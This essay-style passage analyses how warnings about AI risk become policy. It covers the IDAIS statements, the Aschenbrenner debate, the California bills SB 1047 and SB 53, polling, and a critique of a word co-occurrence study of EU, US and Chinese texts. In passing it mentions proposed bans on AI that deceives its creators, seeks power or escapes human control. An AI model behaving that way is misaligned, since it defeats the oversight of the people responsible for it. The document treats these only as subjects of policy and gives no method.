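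The IDAIS scientists asked for much more. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The participants' statement, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described a possible existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". It recommended that governments require registration of models above a certain capability level.

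In Beijing the following March, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, scientists proposed a ban on developing systems that could copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international agreements on emergencies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes their plan, under which developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines proposed in Beijing.

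The extinction statement used more alarming wording than the IDAIS statements but proposed a weaker remedy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first. The Oxford statement had recommended the registration part of such a system, and the Beijing statement went further and proposed outright bans. A ban agreed by treaty would still follow ordinary diplomatic procedure, but it would go far beyond routine risk management.

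The nuclear comparison does not distinguish the two groups either. The Beijing scientists recalled that scientists and governments had helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, and Hendrycks had made much the same point. A different writer can use the same history to argue that a country must build the bomb before its enemy does.

### The nation as the thing in danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner made roughly that argument in "Situational Awareness", a long essay published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI and later founded an investment firm. He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to decide which country was dominant, and wrote that "the United States must win". According to Dubach's summary in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he wanted the leading AI companies to meet the security standards of a bomber programme. He also expected the state to absorb them into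 a national project by 2027 or 2028.

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman (2024) replied that Aschenbrenner's essay was dangerous because of the threat it emphasised. He counted 31 uses of "national security", 6 of "humanity" and 7 of "existential". He judged that only one of those seven clearly meant a danger from AI to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. He drew on Nathan Sears's argument that great powers tend to neglect threats to humanity when each is defending itself. Futerman thought Aschenbrenner was helping to start the race he claimed to predict.

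The word count shows what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not how his argument fits together. One commenter on Futerman's post quoted a passage in which Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of a year or two so that developers would have time to make superintelligence safe, for example by pausing for an extra six months. On this reading, the nation's lead is a means of protecting humanity. Futerman answered that treating AI as a matter of national security would have the same effects whatever the motive. He may be right, in which case we learn less about a policy from the referent object than from the remedy.

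Threats to a nation and threats to humanity also overlap. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of requiring AI companies to guard their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to stop China from copying them. This would also make it harder for terrorists to obtain the model, so a measure aimed at one rival would benefit everyone. In other cases, a measure meant to protect one nation increases the danger to humanity. For example, if one state seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, its rivals might bomb its data centres.

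Futerman accepted that the material world affects how easily something becomes a security issue, but held that the speech act socially constructs the issue and that this construction is "decisive". Charlie Harrison, another commenter, thought he had not justified this, and suggested that military and economic incentives could be as influential as the rhetoric or more so. Stephen Clare similarly objected that Futerman treated the matter as a choice between narratives and left out incentives. Aschenbrenner had argued that a treaty would be unstable because each side would gain too much by breaking it, and if he was right, a better story about humanity would not hold the treaty together.

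Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage about treaties. He replied that the instability depended on a particular view of how states behave, and that states which mainly want security might prefer a stable agreement. He had made a similar argument in the original post. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a state that fell behind might attack before its rival finished building it, so both sides would have reason not to start. This argument is sensible, but it is about incentives, and whether it works depends on what nuclear weapons and superintelligence can do.

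His better evidence for the power of belief comes from the Cold War. Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed. In both cases a government raced harder than the facts required, but it had a real enemy, so belief exaggerated a rivalry that already existed. Harrison's objection stands, at least until someone finds a narrative that started a race between states with little to gain from it.

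### Must AI become a matter of national security?

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (Leicht, 2025) attacked the assumption that governments will inevitably take over advanced AI. Shortly before, Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed that great powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Two years earlier, Hendrycks had framed AI quite differently, calling for global cooperation on extinction risk.

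Leicht uses "securitisation" for any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial actors to the national security establishment, even if no audience has accepted a claim of threat. By this standard, he found little securitisation in early 2025. American defence contracts for AI were small, and he saw no sign of the military hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. The Chinese government, in Leicht's account, was about as involved in AI as it was in car manufacturing.

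Leicht also gave reasons why this might last. Private investors were already paying for AI development because it produced useful products, whereas nuclear weapons might never have existed without government money. Military users needed more reliability than the systems offered. In Washington, the part of Trump's coalition that cared most about AI wanted the government to spend less and stay out of the industry. The first two barriers are material conditions, and the third is political. He said an external shock could overcome them.

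The prophecy arises because some people gain by predicting a takeover. An established AI company with government contracts is harder for a new competitor to displace, and a defence contractor benefits if investors expect military demand. Advocates of AI safety might hope that Republicans who dislike regulating AI as a commercial product will agree to secure it as a strategic one. Other organisations then adopt the language of security to avoid being left out, and money and draft policies follow. This is more persuasive than a claim that words create a threat by themselves, since each step depends on somebody's interests. However, Leicht did not trace a particular policy through these steps, so the mechanism is plausible but unmeasured.

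He also called securitisation irreversible, which seems too strong, since détente is a counterexample. But the reasons he gave, secret information and defence contracts, might make it slower to undo than a minister's speech. The evidence that little had happened yet dates from early 2025, so it doesn't cover the warnings of the following year.

### The warnings of 2026

In April 2026 the IDAIS scientists met in London and signed a statement about attacks that people carry out with AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises their main warning. They expected that within a year, groups with very little technical capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, which would endanger critical infrastructure and national security. In the full text, also published by Tsinghua University,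 they gave hospitals, water supplies, electricity grids and air traffic control as examples. They also expected biological attacks to become easier, but more slowly. They asked governments to test models before release, delay some releases, and set out these duties in a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises.

The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about much the same danger in a joint statement in June. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* reports that the agencies expected the next models to greatly strengthen hackers and saw little time left to prepare. Few speakers have more authority on security, and their message was urgent. Yet Computer Weekly lists their advice as installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting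 who has access and rehearsing for incidents, all of which a well-run IT department already does. Officials can evidently describe a threat in the strongest terms and still recommend routine measures.

Some warnings in 2026 were about a rival country. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from July, mentions that American AI companies were again stressing the risks of China's rise in AI. The implied referent object is the United States, or its lead in AI, and the danger comes from a competitor's success.

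Chinese officials, meanwhile, had started to talk about AI itself escaping control. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, within a global framework based on consensus. MIRI, an American organisation that wants international limits on AI, compiled the memo to show that China was willing to cooperate, so its quotations are useful but not a balanced sample. The memo also quotes the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng, who said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. His referent object was humanity, as it had been for the scientists of 2023.

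Plenty of official language remained closer to risk management or ordinary politics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, sorts the dangers into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. At a United Nations dialogue in July, the American representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* adds that, of the groups consulted beforehand, only governments put help with building AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first.

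In 2023 the IDAIS scientists wrote about humanity and the coming decades, but in London they wrote about national infrastructure and the next twelve months, named terrorists and lone individuals as the likely attackers, and called the danger an "imminent threat". By the criteria of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, this is closer to the threat grammar, although the remedies are still mostly regulation. The scientists kept their older concern, describing the cyber danger as a warning about later ones, including loss of control. Each meeting also had its own topic, such as AI systems that deceive people at the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, so the London statement might have been different with another agenda.

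There was also a material change behind the new wording. The London scientists cited AI systems that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They could not have cited anything similar in 2023. If the systems had become more dangerous, the scientists may have changed their language for that reason, and a study that attributes a later policy to the language would overstate the effect of speech.

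China shifted in the opposite direction, from the misuse of particular applications towards the behaviour of AI itself. In the DigiChina collection, Rebecca Arcesati calls Xi's remark his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already described a revised Chinese safety framework with loss of control at the top of its principles and "circuit breakers" among its remedies. Xiaomeng Lu, in the same collection as Arcesati, links the change to China's position in the industry. When Chinese models were well behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant, but that became harder as the models caught up.

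Arcesati is more cautious about what Xi meant. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", which can mean political control or a preference for domestic technology as well as safety. She suggests watching whether the government speeds up technical safety research or tightens its control over the industry.

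## Who has to accept a warning before it becomes law?

In the Copenhagen School's terms, everyone who hears a warning about AI is part of the audience, but most of them can't make it law. Voters can worry and scientists can propose a rule, but only legislators can pass it, and in many places a president or governor can then veto it. Léonard and Kaunert (2011), in *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory*, point out that the School's 1998 book gives examples of securitising actors, such as governments and lobbyists, but none of audiences. To explain an AI law with securitisation theory, we first have to work out whose agreement the law needed.

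### Moral and formal support

Balzacq (2005) distinguished moral support, which an audience gives by agreeing that a threat is serious, from formal support, which it gives by authorising a response, for instance in a parliamentary vote. In *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, Roe (2008) used this distinction to study Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq. Roe argues that the public can help a government establish that something is a security issue, but that Parliament's formal support for extraordinary means matters more. On this account, securitisation has an identification stage, when people come to see a threat, and a mobilisation stage, when somebody authorises action against it.

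According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Tony Blair got Parliament's agreement but not the moral support of public opinion. He opened the Iraq war debate on 18 March 2003 with the speech *This is a tough choice, but it is also a stark one*, saying it was right for the House to "pass judgment", and MPs backed him by 412 votes to 149. Roe's stages partly answer McDonald's complaint that the theory does not settle when securitisation happened in this case. The speeches belong to the identification stage and the vote to the mobilisation stage, so a researcher can examine what each contributed to the war.

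However, it is slightly misleading to call Parliament's support for Blair "formal", because British prime ministers can send troops to war under the royal prerogative and no law obliged him to ask MPs first. He needed their votes for political reasons. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, distinguish a legal audience, whose consent is required by the rules of the state, from a political audience, whose consent the people involved perceive as necessary. In 2003 Parliament was mainly a political audience. In AI policy, a governor who can sign or veto a bill is a legal audience, while a large AI company is at most a political one, however much legislators want its approval.

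### Three audiences for one proposal

Léonard and Kaunert borrow a model from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who wanted to know why governments take up an idea when they do. Kingdon described three mostly independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition, such as poverty, as something they should tackle, often because of a crisis or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes before anyone has noticed a problem, and drop any that are unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to their colleagues. In the politics stream, politicians follow the public mood and build coalitions. When the streams come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and someone with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

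Each stream has its own audience. Specialists want evidence about efficiency and feasibility. Politicians bargain, and those who remain unconvinced expect a concession in return for their support. This departs further from the Copenhagen School than Léonard and Kaunert suggest, because a legislator who votes for a bill in exchange for an amendment has consented to the law without necessarily accepting that there is a threat.

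They illustrate the model with a British proposal on asylum. In early 2003 the government published figures showing a record 85,865 asylum applications in the previous year, or 110,700 people including dependants. Ministers and opposition politicians linked asylum to disorder, crime and terrorism, and Blair promised on television to halve the numbers by September. In March he sent the other EU governments a plan to process claims in centres outside the Union. Earlier internal drafts had mentioned terrorists and even "military action as a last resort" in the countries that people were fleeing. The version Blair sent left out both and argued mostly from cost and efficiency.

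The plan still failed. Germany and Sweden opposed it, the European Commission raised legal, budgetary and practical problems, and left-liberal newspapers compared the centres to camps. Britain withdrew the plan in June. Léonard and Kaunert conclude that the government had persuaded its audiences in the problem and policy streams but not in the politics stream. Another reading is possible, because refusing a measure is weak evidence of what an audience believes. Blair had taken the security argument out of the paper, so the other governments could reject the centres without rejecting any claim that asylum seekers were a threat.

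Mark Salter sorts audiences by whether their setting is elite, technocratic, scientific or popular. Wertman and Kaunert describe one of his cases, Total Information Awareness, an American programme to search personal data for signs of terrorism. The defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee supported it, but the Senate rejected it in 2003. Wertman and Kaunert object that neither Salter's model nor Léonard and Kaunert's explains why only some audiences are essential. In this case, the Senate's support was essential because Congress controlled the programme's funding.

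### Audiences that answer back

Audiences may do more than accept or reject a warning. *Agents without agency* (Côté, 2016) compared securitisation theory with 32 empirical studies and found that audiences took an active part in deciding what counted as a threat, although theorists described them as having hardly any agency. Côté's 2015 dissertation, *Social Securitization Theory*, argued that audiences also help select the policy. If so, a legislature may respond to a warning by passing a measure that the original speaker never proposed, and we need to know who changed the proposal.

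Rita Floyd would drop the audience from the theory altogether. Wertman and Kaunert quote her description of it as "a normative concept in analytical disguise", which reflects how Wæver thinks politics should work rather than how it does. In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, she again rejects the idea that an audience must approve securitisation. This is a serious objection where officials already have the powers they need and can use them without anyone's approval. It is much weaker for the study of legislation, because a bill becomes law only if particular people vote for it or sign it, and there are records of who did.

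### What does the public accept?

Opinion polls on AI measure several things that are easy to confuse: whether people are worried about AI, whether they support a rule when a pollster describes one, and whether they care enough about it to change their vote. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. This measures concern, but we can't tell from it whether people had extinction, unemployment or fake videos in mind.

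In a Gallup survey of just over 3,000 American adults in April and May 2025, about 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Because the question included this trade-off, it is more useful than one asking whether people would like AI to be safe. But respondents didn't have to choose between AI rules and, say, cheaper housing, so the result doesn't show how high a priority the issue is for voters. A politician could believe both polls and still expect to ignore them without losing votes at the next election.

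Support for a bill can also depend heavily on how a poll describes it. In August 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that large majorities of Californians supported SB 1047. That month the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told voters in its own poll that the bill could expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars, and found more opposition than support. Both sides could therefore claim public support. Few respondents are likely to have known the bill well, so the polls probably measured reactions to the two descriptions more than settled opinions.

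Experiments give better evidence about how a warning affects people. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

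Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. Each group read about one topic: existential risk from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

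The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 points but was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. The best evidence for distraction came from the second study, where people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

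An existential framing can therefore change what people believe, but the effect was small, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the researchers measured it straight after people had read the headlines. It might fade within days or build up over months of similar news. The second study also included questions about support for AI policies, but the published analysis is about how people perceive the risks, so it tests what Roe calls identification, not mobilisation.

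Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that warning about extinction is a good way to mobilise people. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link between the warning and their own lives. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages to support this. They work for communications and policy organisations that want the public to engage with AI, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. Their argument is compatible with the experiments, because someone can begin to find extinction slightly more plausible and still care much more about keeping a job.

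### California's two bills

California comes close to a natural experiment on audiences. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most advanced AI models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener on the same subject. Many of the campaigners were also the same. Three backers of the first bill, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists two of them among the sponsors of SB 53.

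SB 1047 had strong formal support in the legislature, passing 32 to 1 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, so the bill needed either Newsom's consent or at least six more Assembly votes to become law.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). It also required safety tests and applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). SB 53 relies much more on disclosure. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on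 catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covered | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train | Developers of frontier models, with lighter reporting for those that make less than $500 million |
| Main duties | Run safety tests, give safety plans to the attorney general, be able to shut models down | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
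| Liability | The attorney general could hold a developer liable for harm or an imminent threat to public safety | The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the act's rules |
| Governor's decision | Veto | Signature |

The duties changed more than the wording between SB 1047 and SB 53. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) call the framing of SB 1047 "distinctly alarmist" and quote a passage about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". SB 53 replaced "Safe and Secure Innovation" in the title with "Transparency". In a press release quoted in Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025), the governor praised the bill for building public trust. But SB 53 still requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks. Both bills call for companies to take precautions, so they are closer to riskification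 than to securitisation.

### Why did the governor change his answer?

Newsom seems to have accepted much of the warning about advanced AI when he vetoed the bill in 2024, or at least found it wise to say so. He wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting to protect the public. It is therefore unlikely that he acted differently a year later because someone had persuaded him that advanced AI was dangerous.

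Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In passages quoted by the *Los Angeles Times* and Michigan Public (2024), he said this could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This objection can't have been decisive by itself, since he later signed SB 53, which also concentrates on frontier developers. He also described SB 1047's requirements as "stringent" and thought they could burden leading Californian companies competing in a global race, a complaint that fits his later decision better.

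SB 53 placed a lighter burden on those companies, and amendments in the legislature reduced it further. The California Assembly's analysis lists an amendment that cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 1% of the cost of training any model that SB 1047 would have covered. Other amendments it lists limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and could give the state confidential summaries instead. The amendments also barred local governments from regulating frontier models.

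Industry positions also changed, though not uniformly. Brice describes an intense lobbying campaign against SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. Anthropic asked for amendments to that bill and, after Wiener made many of them, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the Assembly's main amendments and five days before the final Senate vote. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that vote as 29 to 8. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. Newsom therefore signed it without unanimous industry support, but with much less opposition than the year before.

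The effects of the cheaper bill and the change in industry support are difficult to separate, because one probably helped to cause the other. To tell them apart, we would need a cheap bill that the companies fought or an expensive one that they wanted. SB 1047 gives a small hint, since it failed despite Anthropic's qualified approval, but one company's lukewarm letter is a poor test of what a united industry could have achieved.

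Experts also contributed to the change. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that leading researchers would help the state develop better rules, and their working group reported in June 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), SB 53 adopted key elements of that report. In Kingdon's terms, the governor had accepted the problem but disliked the available policy, so he asked specialists for another. This was persuasion of a sort, but about how to deal with AI rather than whether it posed a threat. Newsom also fits Côté's idea of an active audience, because he rejected one proposal and then helped shape the next.

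The most likely explanation is that Newsom wanted a law on catastrophic risk that would not cost Californian companies much. The experts made such a law easier to design and defend, and Anthropic's endorsement made it safer to sign. We cannot say how he would have treated SB 53 without their report or the endorsement, especially since AI models improved and federal politics changed over the same twelve months.

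### New York and the later bills

New York followed a similar course without a veto. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, also about frontier models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that reduced its penalties and brought it closer to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like Newsom, Hochul could demand changes because the bill needed her signature, and she too got a law that would cost companies less than the original bill. This supports the cost explanation, but New York is not an independent case, since SB 53 already existed as a model that companies could accept.

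OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two further California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. They may have done so because they had come to take the risks more seriously, because they already met the duties, or because they preferred these rules to stricter ones. To judge between these explanations, we would need to know whether the companies declared their support before or after legislators removed the costly duties. Support for a bill that still contained those duties would be better evidence that the companies had been persuaded of the risks. We would need the same information to judge company support for SB 315 in Illinois.

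### When does acceptance explain anything?

Saying that SB 1047 failed because the governor rejected it and SB 53 succeeded because he accepted it does little more than restate the outcomes. Balzacq, in *Enquiries into methods* (2011), calls this kind of answer a platitude, if not a tautology.

Acceptance of a warning can explain a policy outcome only if there is evidence of that acceptance apart from the outcome itself, such as Newsom's veto message. The message suggests that he accepted a danger while refusing a law, so disbelief is a poor explanation for the veto. Without the message, a researcher might have concluded that Wiener's warning failed in 2024 and succeeded in 2025, and then searched the speeches for what made the second warning more convincing. A public statement doesn't prove private belief, and records of what Newsom told his advisers would strengthen the case.

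Balzacq also expects a speaker's knowledge to matter less when outside events already give people strong clues that a danger exists. After a serious and visible AI accident, for example, an obscure legislator should find it almost as easy as a famous scientist to get a hearing. If the scientist still did far better, Balzacq would be wrong. Researchers could test this without looking at whether any law had passed.

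Balzacq uses the term "empowering audience" for the people who can enable a speaker to act. In California, this audience included the governor because the state constitution gives him a veto. Existing institutions therefore determined whose acceptance the bill needed, whether or not Wiener warned of catastrophe.

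## Why do the EU, the US and China regulate differently under the same words?

California's constitution determined whose consent Wiener's bills needed. Institutions may also shape the rules officials write after they have accepted a warning. A product inspector who hears that AI is dangerous will probably think of tests and certificates, while an internet censor will think of banned content, and both can write that AI must be "safe". If governments work the same way, the EU, the United States and China could have accepted the same warning and still adopted different rules.

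### One warning, three kinds of rule

Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang defend this explanation in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a preprint of January 2026. They argue that officials follow an *institutional logic*, sociologists' term for the assumptions and routines that people in an institution take for granted. These affect what people see as a problem and as a proper solution. Guo and Zhang combine this idea with Michel Foucault's *dispositif*, roughly the system of laws, offices, paperwork and expert knowledge through which a society manages something.

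The paper tests three hypotheses. In the EU, a "legal-bureaucratic" logic should turn AI into a product that needs a certificate before sale. In the United States, a "market-liberal" logic should turn it into a working system whose risks each sector manages for itself. In China, a "holistic state" logic should turn it into a service that the provider must keep under control to protect social stability. If these hypotheses hold, the same warning would lead to three kinds of rule, and officials who agreed at a summit would still regulate different things at home.

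To test this, Guo and Zhang took official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and counted how often terms appeared close together. They moved a 15-token window through each text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a joined phrase such as "high_risk". They drew a network for each jurisdiction, linking terms that appeared in the same window more often than expected by chance.

The networks look much as the hypotheses predict. The term with the most links is "high risk" in the EU network, "risk" in the American one and *anquan*, which means both safety and security, in the Chinese one. The networks also differ in which terms have the strongest connections to other well-connected terms. In the EU network, these include "conformity assessment" and "notified body", which both belong to product certification. In the American one, they are education, employment and finance, and in the Chinese one,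 they are words for AI-generated material, labels and content.

The word "safety" gives the simplest comparison. It is most closely associated with "health" in the EU texts (a score of 0.517) and with "robustness" in the American ones (0.383). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* is most closely associated with "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that European officials think of safety as the absence of harm to people, American officials as good engineering, and Chinese officials as social order.

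### How the scores work

The scores are values of *normalised pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. If p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y, the formula is:

ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

The numerator is zero if the words are unrelated and grows as they appear together in more windows. Dividing by the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. The result is −1 when the words never appear in the same window and 1 when neither appears without the other.

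In the EU texts, "safety" occurs in 1,626 windows, "health" in 975, and both in 715. The published score implies a total of about 7,440 windows. Two unrelated words with these frequencies would share about 213 windows (1,626 × 975 ÷ 7,440). "Safety" and "health" share about 3.36 times as many, and the natural logarithm of 3.36 is 1.21. The shared windows are 9.6% of the total, and −ln 0.096 is 2.34. Dividing 1.21 by 2.34 gives 0.517. The counts for "security", the next word on the EU list, imply almost exactly the same total, so the figures are consistent.

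The same method gives totals for the other two corpora:

| | EU: "safety" and "health" | US: "safety" and "robustness" | China: *anquan* and "stability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 0.517 | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| Windows with the safety term | 1,626 | 280 | 2,294 |
| Windows with the other term | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Windows with both | 715 | 14 | 128 |
| Implied total of windows | about 7,440 | about 2,010 | about 6,200 |
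| Highest score these frequencies allow | about 0.75 | about 0.40 | about 0.26 |

The bottom row gives the score if every window with the second term also contained the safety term. It shows that we can't use the scores to compare how strongly the terms are associated in different countries. "Stability" has the lowest score of the three, but it occurs near *anquan* in 95% of its windows, while "health" occurs near "safety" in 73%. The Chinese score is low mainly because *anquan* is so common in the Chinese texts that occurring near it is weak evidence of an association.

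### Does the American result hold up?

The American result rests on very little text. The window moves one token at a time, so a single mention of a word appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15, which suggests that the American corpus mentions it only once. The paper's appendix supports this reading. It counts eight mentions each of "machine learning" and "decision making" in the American corpus, and each term appears in exactly 120 windows, or 15 per mention. The appendix also lists American terms with as few as six mentions, but not "robustness".

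So "robustness" probably occurs once in the whole American corpus, right beside "safety", since two neighbouring tokens share 14 windows. "Reliability", in second place, probably also occurs once. The association that is supposed to show how American officials think about safety therefore seems to come from one phrase. This is an inference from the published counts, but they are hard to explain otherwise.

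It also raises a question about what the corpus contains. The paper cites the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The framework discusses robustness and reliability several times, so either most of it was not in the corpus or the processing removed much of it. The most frequent American term is "automated system", with 209 uses. This was the preferred phrase of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper from October 2022 about discrimination, privacy and similar harms. If the Blueprint supplied much of the text, the network may reflect that document's vocabulary more than American policy.

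Guo and Zhang could still be right about the United States. NIST's framework treats safety as one of several technical properties of a trustworthy system, much as they suggest, and a larger corpus might confirm their result.

The European result is better supported, because the appendix lists "safety" 154 times and "health" 83 times. But the counts for joined phrases are inconsistent. The appendix lists "high risk" 440 times, yet the table of words near "safety" gives it 15 windows, too few to hold 440 mentions. The processing must have handled the phrase differently in the two places. The paper infers from the absence of "conformity assessment" in the same table that European officials keep the goal of safety apart from the procedure that enforces it, but that absence may only be a counting error.

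The paper describes *anquan* as a bridge in the Chinese network, the only term that connects technical words such as "model" and "data" with political ones such as "society". Network researchers usually measure bridging by how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others. By this measure, *anquan* scores 0.051 in the appendix, compared with 0.298 for "research and development" and 0.286 for "algorithm". The overlap between safety and security is also partly linguistic, because Chinese uses *anquan* for both. German also uses one word, *Sicherheit*, and the German text of the AI Act is as binding as the English one.

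### What a vocabulary can show

Guo and Zhang's design is circular, a deeper problem that better counting would not solve. They infer each jurisdiction's logic from its policy texts and then use that logic to explain the policy. Inferring an audience's acceptance from a law and then using that acceptance to explain the law is circular in the same way. To show that an institution caused a rule, we need evidence of the institution from before the rule.

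The study also does not measure the warning itself. It assumes that all three systems started with the same claim about AI and each changed it, but the texts contain only the results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that officials in the United States alone made at least two different claims. It is also doubtful that one market-liberal logic covers both a civil rights paper from the White House and a defence commission's report on China.

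The paper also goes too far in concluding that competition for power cannot explain why the rules differ. Its reason is that the three governments are not regulating the same thing, but a government can write consumer rules in its own vocabulary and also compete with a rival for advanced chips, as the United States did with export controls throughout these years. The AI Act could hardly show evidence of such rivalry, because Article 2, in the copy published as AGORA's *EU AI Act*, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

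Governments with different regulatory traditions can still cooperate, although the paper calls the cost of alignment "structurally prohibitive". In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's product tests for telecommunications equipment and several other kinds of goods, without first having to agree on a philosophy of product safety.

### What existed before the warnings?

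A better test is to look at the legal powers and procedures each government had before existential framing became prominent, because those can't be a response to it. The framing became prominent in the spring of 2023, when signatories of an open letter in March called for a pause in training the most powerful models and the extinction statement followed in May.

| | In place by early 2023 | Added later |
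|---|---|---|
| EU | Common framework for product laws (2008), white paper on AI (February 2020), proposal for the AI Act (April 2021) | Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, in the Act adopted in 2024 |
| China | Security assessments for online services (2018), algorithm filing (March 2022), rules on synthetic media (January 2023) | Rules for public generative AI services (August 2023), wider labelling rules (September 2025) |
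| US | Order on AI standards (2019), law that requested a risk framework (January 2021), NIST's voluntary framework (January 2023) | President Biden's executive order (October 2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025 |

### The EU's product law

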